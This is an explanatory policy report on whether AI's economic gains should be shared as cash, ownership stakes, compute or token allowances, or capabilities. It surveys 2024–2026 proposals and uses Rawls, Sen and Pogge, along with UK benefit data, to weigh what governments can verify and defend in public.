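# Choosing What to Share from AI's Economic Gains: Money, Computing Access or Human Capabilities

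## What could be shared, and who proposes it

Advanced AI could make a small number of companies and investors very rich while reducing what many other people can earn. In response, company executives, politicians, lawyers and economists have proposed ways to share AI gains. These gains are the income and wealth that exist because of advanced AI, whether AI companies, their investors or the wider economy hold them. Most of the proposals promise something to every citizen, but they differ on what citizens would receive.

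Suppose a government collects $12 billion from AI companies in a year and divides it equally among ten million adults. Each adult's share is worth $1,200, and the government has to decide what form that share takes.

- **Cash:** $100 arrives in each adult's bank account every month.
- **Ownership shares:** each adult gets an account holding $1,200 of investments, whose value moves with the market.
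- **Compute access:** each adult finds a monthly balance on her phone and spends it on AI models.
- **Capabilities:** each adult gets whatever help she needs to become able to do some agreed thing, such as contest an eviction, so her neighbor may cost the government more or less than she does.

### The terms

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A shareholder has a claim on part of the profits and usually a vote on how the company is run. In the strict sense, a dividend is a payment from a company to its shareholders, and a public fund that owns shares can pass such payments on to citizens. Politicians also use the word for any cash payment tied to AI, even when it doesn't depend on owning shares. For example, Kim Yong-beom, a former policy chief to South Korea's president, suggested an "AI dividend" in May 2026 that would be funded by surplus tax revenue, according to a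 Chinese survey of such plans, 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026).

Compute is the processing power of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. Companies count and bill the use of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in tokens. A large model generally uses more compute to produce each token than a small one. An allowance of a million tokens therefore provides very different amounts of help depending on which model produces them.

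Writers use "capability" in two senses. For the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who developed the idea in a dispute with John Rawls over how to compare people's positions, a capability is something a person is really able to do or be. AI researchers use the word for what a machine can do. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025), for instance, adds an "AI capability parameter" to a model of economic growth, where it raises productivity on the tasks that machines can automate. Either kind of capability can rise without the other. For example, an AI system may draft an excellent legal appeal while a tenant who has no phone or reads little English is no better able to stay in her home. From here on, "capability" has only Sen's meaning, and "model performance" means what an AI system can do.

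### The proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has favored cash, compute and ownership at different times. He started with cash. Through the nonprofit OpenResearch, he backed a trial that ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Asia Business Daily reports that 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month in the trial, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50.

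In May 2024, before the results were out, Sam Altman suggested another idea on the All-In podcast. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* reports that he wondered whether the future might look "more like universal basic compute than universal basic income". A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of their income or whether they work. Under universal basic compute, everyone would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a model that did not yet exist, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes his reason: "You own like part of the productivity."

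It was a passing thought, and TechSpot noted that he never went into detail. In the same interview he still defended cash, saying that people given money "would make good decisions". But on April 30, 2026, he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. He now wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. A few weeks later Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reported that he favored universal basic compute, which is narrower than what he had said, because he had not limited the shared ownership to compute.

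Altman's interest in ownership predates 2026. Mentat's *The robot tax, rebranded* traces OpenAI's current thinking to a plan he published in 2021, which included a 2.5% tax. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been privately pitching a government stake in AI companies to US officials well before the idea became a public fight. By July OpenAI was in very early talks about giving the government a 5% stake in the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The shares might reach households through "Trump accounts", federal investment accounts for children. Investors told Axios that the offer seemed like a publicity stunt. Weeks worries that private schemes of this kind replace democratic citizenship with dependence on a company.

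OpenAI's official position is broader than its chief executive's. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first released in April, offers ideas that the company calls "early and exploratory". Its summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists a Public Wealth Fund that would invest on behalf of all citizens, a "Right to AI", meaning affordable, widely available access along with training, and cash support that expands automatically when disruption passes a threshold. The summary gives no amounts for the cash, ownership or access it proposes. A passage quoted by Futurism says that the fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" and leaves governments and AI companies to work out where the starting money comes from. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ranks AI with literacy and electricity as a condition of taking part in the economy, but that comparison doesn't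 specify how much AI each person is owed.

Anthropic's proposals for what to share depend on how bad unemployment gets. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reported this as a call on governments to act, leaving out some of the condition. Amodei also mentioned universal capital accounts, a form of universal basic capital, in which each person owns income-producing assets.

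Anthropic's own framework, on its page *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties each step to the level of unemployment. At around 5%, Anthropic would make more people eligible for existing capital accounts and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies, not just index funds as they do today. At 10%, the priority would be expanding unemployment insurance. Anthropic would turn to basic income, public funds and equity sharing only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and it says it is less sure of the right answers there. 凤凰网 reports that in October 2026 the company also announced it would put 5% of its shares into a "public benefit fund", subject to shareholders' approval.

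The main proposal in Congress is a public stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18, 2026 that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund and start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump also wants Americans to have a stake in AI companies. But Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vance objects to the yearly payment. He says cash redistribution makes poor people subservient to rich ones, and he prefers "pre-distribution", by which he means a seat at the bargaining table.

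Elon Musk has backed giving people both cash and stock. He has called for federal checks that amount to a "universal high income". In October 2026, within hours of Anthropic's announcement, he said he would give every American child one share of SpaceX, the parent of his AI company xAI.

The law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) makes the most specific proposal for sharing access to AI, in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*. He wants Congress to guarantee every American a "Token Floor", a monthly allocation of tokens to spend with any certified provider. He thinks Altman's version is flawed because a single private company would control what people get.

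Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, an economic researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, care most about timing. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, they argue for "predistribution", by which they mean giving people productive resources (skills, AI tools, a basic allocation of compute and stakes in a national fund) before the wealth concentrates. They expect that by the time large cash transfers become necessary, the owners of AI will have enough political power to escape the tax that would fund the transfers, and everyone else will have too little to insist on it. They concede that a basic income could serve the same purpose if it came early enough, but doubt that it will.

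In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, the economists Phil Trammell and Ho (2026) take the same fear seriously but think it may be too fatalistic. They point out that almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. This shows that such transfers can last while most voters still work and pay tax, but it is weaker evidence that they would last in a society where most voters don't.

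| Proposer | What a person would get | Unit | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2024 | A slice of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or give away | Compute | Everyone |
| Altman, April 2026 | Part of a collective ownership | Compute, equities "or something else" | The public |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Returns from a public fund; affordable access to AI | Dollars; no unit for access | Every citizen |
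| Amodei, June 2026 | A basic income if job losses are large and lasting, or a capital account | Dollars; investments | Everyone |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, June 2026 | A yearly payment from a fund that owns AI stock | Dollars | Everyone in America |
| Frazier, August 2026 | A monthly allocation for any certified model | Tokens | Every American |
| Musk, October 2026 | One share of SpaceX | Shares | American children |
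| Huang and Manning | Skills, AI tools, compute and ownership stakes, early | Mixed | People worldwide |

No proposal in the table measures a person's share by what she becomes able to do. Huang and Manning come closest, since they cite Sen and want investment in people's skills. But a training course is still a resource, and two people can leave the same course with very different abilities.

### Why anything other than cash?

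A person with cash can buy shares, AI tokens or a course, so anyone who proposes handing out one of these directly needs to explain why cash wouldn't do. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for sharing ownership directly. First, people might save too little of their cash or invest it badly. Second, concentrated ownership might harm everyone, including those who would never have bought a share, because very rich owners can distort politics. Third, the state might be able to invest for people more cheaply, since a large fund can reach private investments that small savers cannot.

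These reasons don't apply equally well to AI use. The cost saving plausibly applies, since Frazier would have the Treasury negotiate bulk purchases. The argument about political power applies much less well, because a person who holds a million tokens has no vote in the company that honors them. Altman's phrase about owning part of the productivity blurs the difference between owning a machine and having a right to use it, even a right the holder can resell.

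### Raising the money, choosing the good, choosing the people

Most of these proposals specify how to raise the money, what to hand out, and who receives it. These choices are largely independent, but the terms used to describe the proposals make that hard to see.

Four of the plans involve "a stake in AI", but recipients would own one under only two of them. Under the Sanders bill, the government would collect stock and pay citizens in dollars. A proposal reported by Semafor, which also uses the name "AI Dividend", would make direct payments funded by government equity stakes and a tax on AI usage. Musk's gift to children and Anthropic's capital accounts would put investments in people's own names.

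Tokens can also be the unit for both charging companies, as in a token tax, and crediting people, as in Frazier's floor. Frazier would fund the floor with a charge on the revenue of large AI developers or with money from an existing broadband fund. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes collecting the tax immediately and deciding later how to use it.

Proposers can also choose freely who receives the benefit. Asia Business Daily reports that a small American program, also called "AI Dividend", launched in March 2026 and pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who lost jobs or income to AI. Its organizers could have given those workers shares instead, just as Musk could have given the children cash.

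The rest of this report covers what to hand out, and discusses taxes and eligibility only where they change what a government can deliver or check.

### What a government would have to check

Frazier illustrates his plan with an invented character, Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice, while her free chatbot limits her to five exchanges. Suppose her government owes her a share of AI's economic gains.

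An entitlement check establishes that a claimant is a real person, belongs to the eligible group, and has not already claimed under another name. Every good on the list needs this check, which can be intrusive. Worldcoin, another of Altman's projects, scans people's irises to identify them before giving them a digital currency. TechSpot reports that privacy concerns led Spain and Portugal to ban it temporarily and Kenya to order it to stop.

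A delivery check confirms that the recipient received the right amount of the good. A bank record is enough to confirm this for cash, and a register entry is enough for shares. Tokens are harder to check because the balance can be correct even when the model is slow or weaker than the one the government paid for.

A result check establishes what the good enabled Maria to do, in this case whether she could answer the eviction notice. A government that promised her $100 can skip this check, because it kept its promise when the money arrived, and what she did with it is her business. A government that promised her a capability has kept its promise only if she can in fact contest the eviction, so the delivery check and the result check become the same check. Even the entitlement check then requires looking into her life, because how much help the government owes her depends on what she could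 already do without it.

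## Setting the tests: what can be checked and defended in public

To decide whether Maria has received a fair share, a government has to compare her position with other people's, and it must first decide what to measure. John Rawls, the philosopher who published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, wanted to compare the means people have, while Amartya Sen wanted to compare what people can do with those means. Their dispute is partly about fairness and partly about what a government can find out about its citizens, and what citizens can find out about one another and their government.

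### Comparing people by what they have

Rawls starts from the fact that free people want different things. One woman lives for her church and her brother for his business, and no argument will get them to agree on which life is better. But they share a tax system, so they need an agreed way to tell when a change in it has made one of them better off. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Rawls proposes comparing people by their shares of primary goods, the all-purpose means that people need whatever they live for. He lists five kinds: basic liberties such as freedom of thought; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that come with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the "social bases of self-respect", meaning the features of institutions that give citizens a sense of their own worth.

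Everyone gets the same liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Shares of the other goods may differ only if the differences bring the greatest benefit to the people who have least. Rawls calls this rule the difference principle. In its simplest form, which he uses for most of the essay, it covers only income and wealth.

An official can apply the rule without asking how anyone feels. Whether a country protects freedom of conscience depends on its laws and how the authorities enforce them, and Rawls calls these facts "open to public view". He grants that income and wealth are hard to measure well, but once a measure exists, anyone can in principle work out how much a citizen has.

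Two formulas in the essay show how much information this saves. A modern form of utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, would compute each person's well-being as

w = u(x, y)

where x lists her circumstances, such as her goods and rights, and y lists everything about the person herself that affects her satisfaction: her abilities, tastes and aims. Rawls's index of primary goods is instead

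g = f(x, p)

where x now lists only her primary goods and p stands for the features that all citizens share as cooperating members of society. Because p is the same for everyone, an official has to look up only x. To fill in y for Maria, the same official would have to learn a great deal about her.

Leaving out y means ignoring some real differences. Rawls imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines. Equal incomes would leave the second person less satisfied, but Rawls would give that person nothing extra. He argues that people can adjust their tastes to the income they expect, and that it would be unfair to charge frugal people for someone else's lack of foresight. Once society has provided fair shares, citizens are responsible for fitting their plans to them. By this reasoning, someone who wants more AI use than her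 allowance covers is not entitled to it, however strong her desire.

Rawls can also tell a citizen who would have preferred some other good that the list favors neither her way of life nor her neighbor's. But that answer works only for goods that are all-purpose. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, points out that a list of resources can be partisan too, for example if it includes access to performances of Verdi. Dollars are closer to Rawls's ideal than opera tickets are. AI tokens fall somewhere in between, depending on the rules for using them. If Maria can sell her tokens, she holds something close to money. If she can't, and she dislikes dealing with chatbots, the tokens are of little use to her.

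### Equal shares, unequal results

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture given at Stanford three years before Rawls's essay appeared, Sen (1979) objected to comparing people by primary goods. His example was a disabled man who gets less out of each dollar than other people do. Utilitarians might give him a smaller income than average, because others would get more satisfaction from the money. Sen also found it hard to accept that the difference principle would give him neither more nor less on account of his disability.

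Suppose two neighbors each receive $1,200 from an AI fund. One uses a wheelchair and spends $900 getting to work, while the other spends $200 on a bus pass. Their shares are equal, but the first has $300 left and the second has $1,000. They differ in conversion, the step from having a resource to being able to do something with it. Sen argued that such differences are widespread because people's needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and body size. He accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for treating goods themselves as the advantage, when the advantage lies in what goods do for people.

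Measuring satisfaction wouldn't solve the problem. The disabled man might be cheerful by nature, or expect little from life, and so report that he is as happy as anyone even though he can't get up the stairs. Sen concluded that equality should take account of "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, get enough nourishment, be clothed and sheltered, and take part in the life of the community. In terms of Rawls's formulas, Sen puts back part of y, so that a person's abilities count again but her particular tastes and aims still don't.

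The information that Rawls's index made unnecessary is then needed again. Sen acknowledged that combining several capabilities into one index is a serious problem, and that the weights would depend on each society's conventions.

In the 1982 essay, Rawls assumed that everyone's physical and psychological capacities fall within a normal range, and he left special medical needs for later. He conceded in a footnote that Sen's basic capabilities may turn out to be an "essential complement" to primary goods in such cases. The two men therefore disagreed less about severe disability than their followers sometimes suggest. They still disagreed about whether a theory of justice can start with the normal range, and about how much of the variation within that range it should count.

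Pogge narrows the dispute further by showing that a government can account for many differences without examining individuals. A job selling fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse than the same job in San Diego for $900, because the Alaskan worker has to buy a heavy coat and heat her home. A resource measure can subtract those standard costs for everyone who lives in Alaska. Pogge treats some disabilities similarly. If traffic signals can be seen but not heard, society is treating blind people worse than others and can compensate them with free guide dogs. If the signals can also be heard, justice may not require the dogs, even though blind people may still get around less easily than sighted people.

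Under the same approach, a government would check the court's eviction notices instead of testing Maria's reading. If the court sends them only in dense legal English, the government can require plain notices in English and Spanish for every tenant.

Institutional repairs of this kind leave some differences untouched, and on these Pogge sides with Rawls. He imagines a man in a harsh environment whose metabolism requires 50 percent more food than other people's. Producing the extra food takes six hours of labor a day, so the man says justice requires each of his five companions to work an extra hour, as he would himself. Pogge doubts that justice requires this, though he thinks decent people would feed the man out of humanity or solidarity.

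Pogge acknowledges a practical drawback of that conclusion. Duties of humanity, as he understands them, don't give anyone a right, so someone who depends on them for food can't appeal to a tribunal when it stops. This is a serious weakness in the resource view for anyone who wants recipients of AI gains to be able to contest what they get.

Nobody chooses how well they convert resources, so Pogge argues that people who do it well can complain about paying for a difference they didn't cause. With a fixed pot of money, the cost to them is easy to calculate. If one adult in twenty receives a double share of the $12 billion, everyone else's share falls from $1,200 to about $1,143. The government owes those people a reason for the missing $57, and the fact that the recipients aren't at fault is only part of that reason.

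### What a public rule can measure

Pogge asks whether resources or capabilities can deliver the most plausible *public criterion* of justice, by which he means a rule that a whole society can use to design and reform its institutions. A measure may capture something morally important and still make a bad public rule, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask in the abstract which of the two is the better measure.

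One of Sen's stories illustrates the difference. Annapurna has one gardening job to give and three poor laborers who want it. Dinu is the poorest, Bishanno is the unhappiest, and Rogini has a disease she could cure with the wages. Sen invites the reader to conclude that Rogini should get the job. Pogge replies that even if this is right, it is a conclusion about personal ethics, and different principles may apply to a tax system. Annapurna knows the three laborers, whereas a tax office would have to establish comparable facts about millions of strangers, some of whom would benefit from misleading it.

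His clearest example of the problem concerns work. Suppose a society wants to reward people for how long and how hard they work, but not for talents they were born with. Pogge writes a person's productive contribution as

C = L × H × N

where L is the number of hours she works, H is how hard she works, and N is the quality of the natural endowments she brings to the job. An employer can record L, and in a simple economy someone can at least estimate C. Dividing one by the other gives H × N, her contribution per hour.

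If a worker contributes $20 an hour and the most she could contribute is $40, she is working at half her capacity, so H = 0.5. If she could contribute $100, then H = 0.2, although the record of her work is the same. Under a rule that pays everyone $30 an hour multiplied by H, she earns $15 an hour in the first case and $6 in the second. The $9 difference depends entirely on the most she could contribute, which nobody has observed.

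Watching her more closely at work wouldn't help much, because H also depends on jobs she doesn't have. Someone who works as hard as she can as a waiter, but could have contributed five times as much by working as an engineer, counts as working at a fifth of her capacity. An inspector would have to know how well she would have done in every other career. A rule that rewards effort more than talent also gives her a reason to exaggerate her effort and understate her talent.

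A society therefore has to choose among measures that it can apply, each of which treats someone unfairly by its own standards.

| What counts as a person's share | What the state must know | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Income | People who work longer or harder than others |
| Income per hour worked | Income and hours | People who work harder in each hour |
| Income per unit of contribution | Income and output | People with less natural talent |
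| Income relative to hours and effort (L × H) | Income, hours and effort | Nobody on these grounds, but the state can't measure effort |

Pogge associates the first measure with the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading defender of basic income, the second with Rawls and the third with libertarians. Income per hour depends on how long people work but not how hard, which looks inconsistent. It becomes more attractive once we see that effort can't be separated from talent, so a limit on what we can know gives a reason to prefer one rule of justice over another.

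The argument applies to plans that would vary people's shares of AI gains according to how hard they had tried to find work or retrain. It doesn't apply to a flat payment, which takes no account of L, H or N. A similar problem arises with any promise of a capability. Suppose Maria gets a good AI model and a training session but doesn't answer the eviction notice by the deadline. She may have been unable to answer it, or she may have decided to move in with her sister. The court's file wouldn't show which, but Sen's theory treats the two cases differently, just as it distinguishes a rich person who fasts from a poor person who starves.

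A government can still establish some facts about what people are able to do. Pogge's example concerns a person's total productive talent across every possible job, so it rules out only a fine-grained comparison of everyone's overall endowments. A doctor can establish that a man is blind without knowing his total talent, and many countries already run disability assessments, whose record this report discusses later.

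Pogge makes the same point about capabilities. To compensate people in proportion to their disadvantages, a society would have to agree on which capabilities matter, how to measure and weight each one, and how different bundles of natural endowments compare overall. Sen's usual reply is that people can often agree on a partial ranking, which compares some pairs of people but not others. Pogge answers that a government can't work out from a partial ranking how much to pay each person.

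That is true of a program that adjusts everyone's share. A program that promises only a minimum just has to decide whether someone falls below it. Pogge sees a different danger in minimums. On his account, justice seems to require more spending, with no obvious limit, as long as it could raise somebody who is below the minimum. A government that guarantees a capability therefore has to defend both the minimum and a limit on what it will spend to bring people up to it.

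Pogge still uses capabilities as a guide to which resources matter and a check on whether those resources are enough. If many people above the official poverty line are malnourished, something is wrong with the line or with how households divide their income. Finding that out takes a survey, but the results needn't determine what any one person receives. A government could check an AI allowance similarly by studying a sample of tenants who agreed to take part. If most of them still couldn't contest an eviction, the government would have a reason to change the allowance for everyone.

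### Knowing whether others comply

A good public rule must also let people see whether others are following it. The philosopher Andrew Williams developed this requirement in "Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity" (1998), a reply to G. A. Cohen.

Cohen thought Rawls asked too little of talented people. Rawls's difference principle allows a surgeon to earn far more than others if higher pay gets her to work more and the poorest people benefit. Cohen argued that she could do the same work for less money, and would if she sincerely believed in the principle. He wanted an egalitarian ethos, as well as the law, to guide people's choices about jobs and pay.

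Williams replied that rules of justice have to be public in three respects. People must be able to know that a rule applies to them, what it requires of them, and how far others are complying with it. Cohen's ethos has trouble meeting the last two requirements. It allows people to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, and to ask for more pay if their work is unusually burdensome. A neighbor can't tell whether the surgeon is being greedy or asking for fair compensation for work she finds miserable. Pogge gives a similar example in which Ann and Sam do the same job equally well, but Ann enjoys it and Sam finds it painful. If Sam's pain entitled him to more money, anyone could claim to be in pain to get more too.

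Cohen answered that people can live by norms that nobody can check precisely. In Britain during the Second World War, people expected one another to do their bit for the war effort, though no one could have said exactly how much that was. The political theorist Andrew Lister has defended a looser version of publicity that allows for such cases, and he connects it with reciprocity. People have reason to do their part if others are doing theirs, so they need reasonable assurance that others are doing so, which can fall well short of exact knowledge.

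Both versions were made for arguments about personal conduct. A government payment is an easier case because it comes with a written rule and records, but weak designs can still fail Williams's three requirements. If caseworkers hand out tokens "according to need" and decide for themselves what that means, an applicant can't know what the rule requires in her case, and her neighbor can't know whether the office treated the two of them alike.

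The strict and loose versions give different results when the good is a service. Nobody can know how well an AI model performed in every conversation with every recipient. But an independent laboratory could test a random sample of accounts each month and publish the results. That would give recipients the reasonable assurance that Lister's version requires, but the service would still fail a strict reading of Williams's third condition.

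Neither version requires Maria's neighbors to see her bank balance. She can compare her payment with the published rule, and auditors can compare total payments with the number of people eligible. Tools such as anonymous credentials, which let someone prove she qualifies without revealing who she is, might reduce what the paying agency itself learns.

Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of society. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in "Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence" (2022) that AI systems are now part of how those institutions work, for example when they help decide who gets a loan, a benefit or bail. He concludes that these systems should meet a standard of public justification, respect citizens' rights and be judged with particular attention to the people who are worst off. His argument concerns how institutions use AI and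 doesn't establish that anyone is owed an allowance of it. But it does imply that an allowance can't make up for an institution's unjust use of AI. If Maria's court used an AI system that misread tenants' replies, giving her more tokens wouldn't correct the injustice.

### The cost of proving a need

Making someone prove a fact about herself can harm her, even when the fact is easy to establish. Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, raised this problem for a family of theories called luck egalitarianism. On these theories, an inequality is unfair if it comes from something a person isn't responsible for, such as being born with few marketable talents, but not if it comes from her own choices, such as playing tennis all day while her neighbor works. To act on this distinction, a state would have to find out whether each person's disadvantage came from her own choices.

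Wolff considers someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. To show that he isn't lazy and qualify for support, he has to persuade an official that he has tried his best and that nobody wants what he has to offer. He also has to admit this to himself. Wolff calls this a "shameful revelation" and thinks it would undermine people's self-respect even in a society committed to equality. He takes it as a reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

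Elizabeth Anderson made a related objection a year later in "What Is the Point of Equality?". She imagined the state enclosing a letter with each benefit check, explaining that the recipient was getting extra money because her talents were worth so little on the market. Wolff objects to what claimants have to disclose, whereas Anderson's objection is to what the state tells them, so it would hold even if officials could learn everything they needed without asking. She argues that people are owed the capabilities they need to avoid oppression and to take part in society as equal citizens.

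Pogge doubts that this solves her problem. Her state would supply wheelchairs, and perhaps plastic surgery for people who can't appear in public without shame, so it would have to send letters much like the ones she mocks. His deeper worry is that people who claim help as a matter of justice must present themselves as worse endowed *overall*. Pointing to one limitation isn't enough, because everyone has some, including the people who would have to pay. He asks whether Stephen Hawking, who had a severe motor neuron disease and extraordinary gifts, was worse endowed than the able-bodied clerks whose taxes would pay to help him move around.

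Pogge's worry is convincing for a program that ranks people by their overall endowments, but few real programs do that. A government can provide a wheelchair because someone can't walk, without judging her other qualities. It has to explain why it compensates for that limitation and not for a poor memory, but it can explain this to the public without asking the claimant to belittle herself.

Firth (2013) gives the most direct reply to Wolff in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*. Firth argues that emotions contain beliefs. To be ashamed of lacking something, a person has to believe that the lack makes her worth less in some serious way, not just that the thing would be nice to have. Most people who sing badly regret it without being ashamed. In a thoroughly egalitarian society, people wouldn't think that a person's worth depended on her marketable talents, so they could admit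 without shame to an official that they lacked such talents. Firth admits that they might still be embarrassed, but they would only have to tell one suitable official, much as a patient tells a doctor.

An obvious objection is that many people today would deny that talent determines a person's worth, yet would still be ashamed to say they were too untalented to get a job. Firth answers that they don't fully believe what they say. She compares them to a woman who insists that her partner is faithful but becomes jealous whenever he comes home late. The philosopher Timothy Hinton objects that talents matter because careers matter, and that egalitarians would also want successful careers. Firth replies that this changes the subject. It does seem possible to be deeply disappointed about a career without feeling worth less as a person.

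If the reply succeeds, Wolff's conflict between fairness and respect would not arise in an ideal society. The reply is much less useful to a government that has to send out application forms next year, because Firth's explanation of present-day shame implies that today's applicants would feel it. Wolff returned to the subject in 2010 and considered gentler procedures, such as sensitive interviews combined with counseling. He concluded that ideal theories of equality are likely to go wrong if governments apply them without thinking hard about their effects on people. Firth accepts this conclusion and calls it obvious.

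Wolff's example also depends on jobs being easy to get. If AI put most of a country's translators out of work, a translator who applied for help would reveal little about herself beyond her occupation. Under a plan that starts payments when national unemployment reaches a certain level, as Anthropic's framework does, the test is a fact about the economy, so no one has to explain a personal failure. The problem returns when most people have found new work and a few haven't, or when the promised good is an ability that claimants must show they lack.

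### Six questions for any good

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about cash, shares, AI access, capabilities or any other good that a government might distribute.

1. **What exactly must someone observe?** For cash, shares and tokens, it is whatever the delivery check covers. For a capability, it is what Maria could do if she tried. If the fact combines two things that nobody can separate, as effort and talent combine in hourly output, the rule has to work without separating them.

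2. **Is it a fact about a person or about an institution?** Inspecting a court's notices, a fund's accounts or an AI provider's service intrudes on nobody's private life. A program that examines individuals should be able to say why examining the institution wouldn't be enough.

3. **How often must someone observe it?** A register can record a grant of shares once, while monthly cash needs a record every month. AI providers can change their models at any time, so a test from January may say little about the service in June. People's abilities change too, with illness, age and practice, and a program that tracks them has to keep coming back.

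4. **Who can contest the result, and with what evidence?** Maria can dispute a missing payment with a bank statement. If an assessor decides that she is able to handle her own eviction case, she has to argue that she is less capable than he thinks, which is the position Wolff wanted to keep people out of. An appeal may be easier to bear if a tenants' group can challenge the rule or the test on behalf of everyone affected.

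5. **How do mistakes come to light?** A missing deposit is obvious to the person who expected it. A weak AI model may give Maria a confident, wrong answer about her deadline, and she may not find out until she loses. Some mistakes leave no trace in an agency's files at all, because the people who were too ashamed or confused to apply never appear there. Finding them takes a survey of people outside the program.

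6. **What can the government say to someone who wanted a different good?** Cash is the easiest to defend, since she can spend it on the good she wanted. If she wanted cash and got tokens, the government needs a better answer, such as a bulk discount or the right to sell what she doesn't use. "You would have wasted the money" might even be true of some recipients, but it isn't a reason that many of them could accept.

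## Paying cash: setting the amount, the recipients and the checks

Most of these questions are easy to answer for cash, but a government that chooses cash still has to decide who gets it, whether to pay individuals or households, and how the amount should change as AI gains grow or shrink. These decisions affect how much the government needs to know about Maria, which may be almost nothing or a great deal.

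### Flat or means-tested

A flat payment gives every eligible adult the same sum. To pay Maria, the government only has to confirm who she is, that she lives in the country and that she is still alive. A means-tested payment goes only to people whose resources fall below a certain level, so the government also needs to know her income, her savings and whether she lives with a partner who has money. These facts keep changing, and someone has to report each change. Her taqueria might earn her $4,000 one month and $1,500 the next.

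Means-testing allows larger payments to poorer people from the same budget. The $12 billion that gives ten million adults $1,200 each would give the poorest five million $2,400 each. A flat payment combined with a higher income tax can have much the same effect. Suppose the government pays everyone $1,200 and adds 2 cents to the tax on each dollar of income up to $60,000. Someone who earns $30,000 comes out $600 ahead, and someone who earns $60,000 or more comes out even. A means-tested benefit that starts at $1,200 and shrinks by 2 cents for each dollar earned would also leave the first person $600 ahead and the second even.

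The means test requires poor people to prove that they are poor before they get any money. The flat payment avoids this by going to everyone, and the tax office later recovers part of it using records it already keeps.

### What goes wrong in practice

Britain pays both near-universal and means-tested benefits, and regularly estimates how much money is paid incorrectly. Child Benefit is available to almost any family with children, although since 2013 families with a high earner have had to repay some or all of it. Universal Credit is a monthly means-tested payment for working-age adults on low incomes.

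Overpayments were 2.0% of Child Benefit spending in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). They were 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Fraud accounted for 6.8 of those 8.5 percentage points. More than 60% of the fraud came from people who hadn't declared earnings, savings or a partner they lived with, and a flat payment to each adult doesn't depend on any of those facts.

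The contrast is sharper for pensioners. DWP overpaid 0.2% on the State Pension, which depends on age and past contributions, but 10.0% on Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up. It overpaid a third of Pension Credit claims, although more than half of those overpayments were under £10 a week.

Many people also fail to claim money that the government owes them. *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026) combined a household survey with a computer model of the benefit rules to estimate take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. In 2023, take-up was about 60% for Universal Credit and the older benefits it is replacing, and about 80% for Child Benefit. HMRC, the tax authority that runs Child Benefit, put its take-up at 87% for 2025 in *Child Benefit Statistics* (2026). The household survey probably misses some recipients, so the gap between the 60% and 80% figures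 is more reliable than either figure.

If a means-tested AI payment had Universal Credit's take-up, two million of the five million poorest adults would get nothing, whereas a flat payment could give them $1,200 each. This loss may be less serious than it looks, because Popova and colleagues found that among eligible people, those with higher incomes and more education were the least likely to claim, while disabled people and lone parents usually did. But people who don't claim can still be poor, even if they are better off than most of those who qualify.

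Adding an income test to a universal benefit may also discourage people who still qualify from claiming it. Take-up of Child Benefit was 97% in 2012, the year before the charge on high earners began. *Trends in child benefit take-up in the UK since 2008* (2026) found that it then fell significantly, even among families whose incomes were too low for the charge to apply. The study doesn't establish the cause, but parents may hear less about a benefit, or value it less, once it is no longer universal.

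### Checking residence

Even where someone lives can be hard to establish. In August 2025 HMRC began using airline data on a large scale to find Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each family's payments immediately. Some people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border, so the data showed them leaving but not returning. HMRC had also dropped an earlier step in which experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that the person still worked in the UK.

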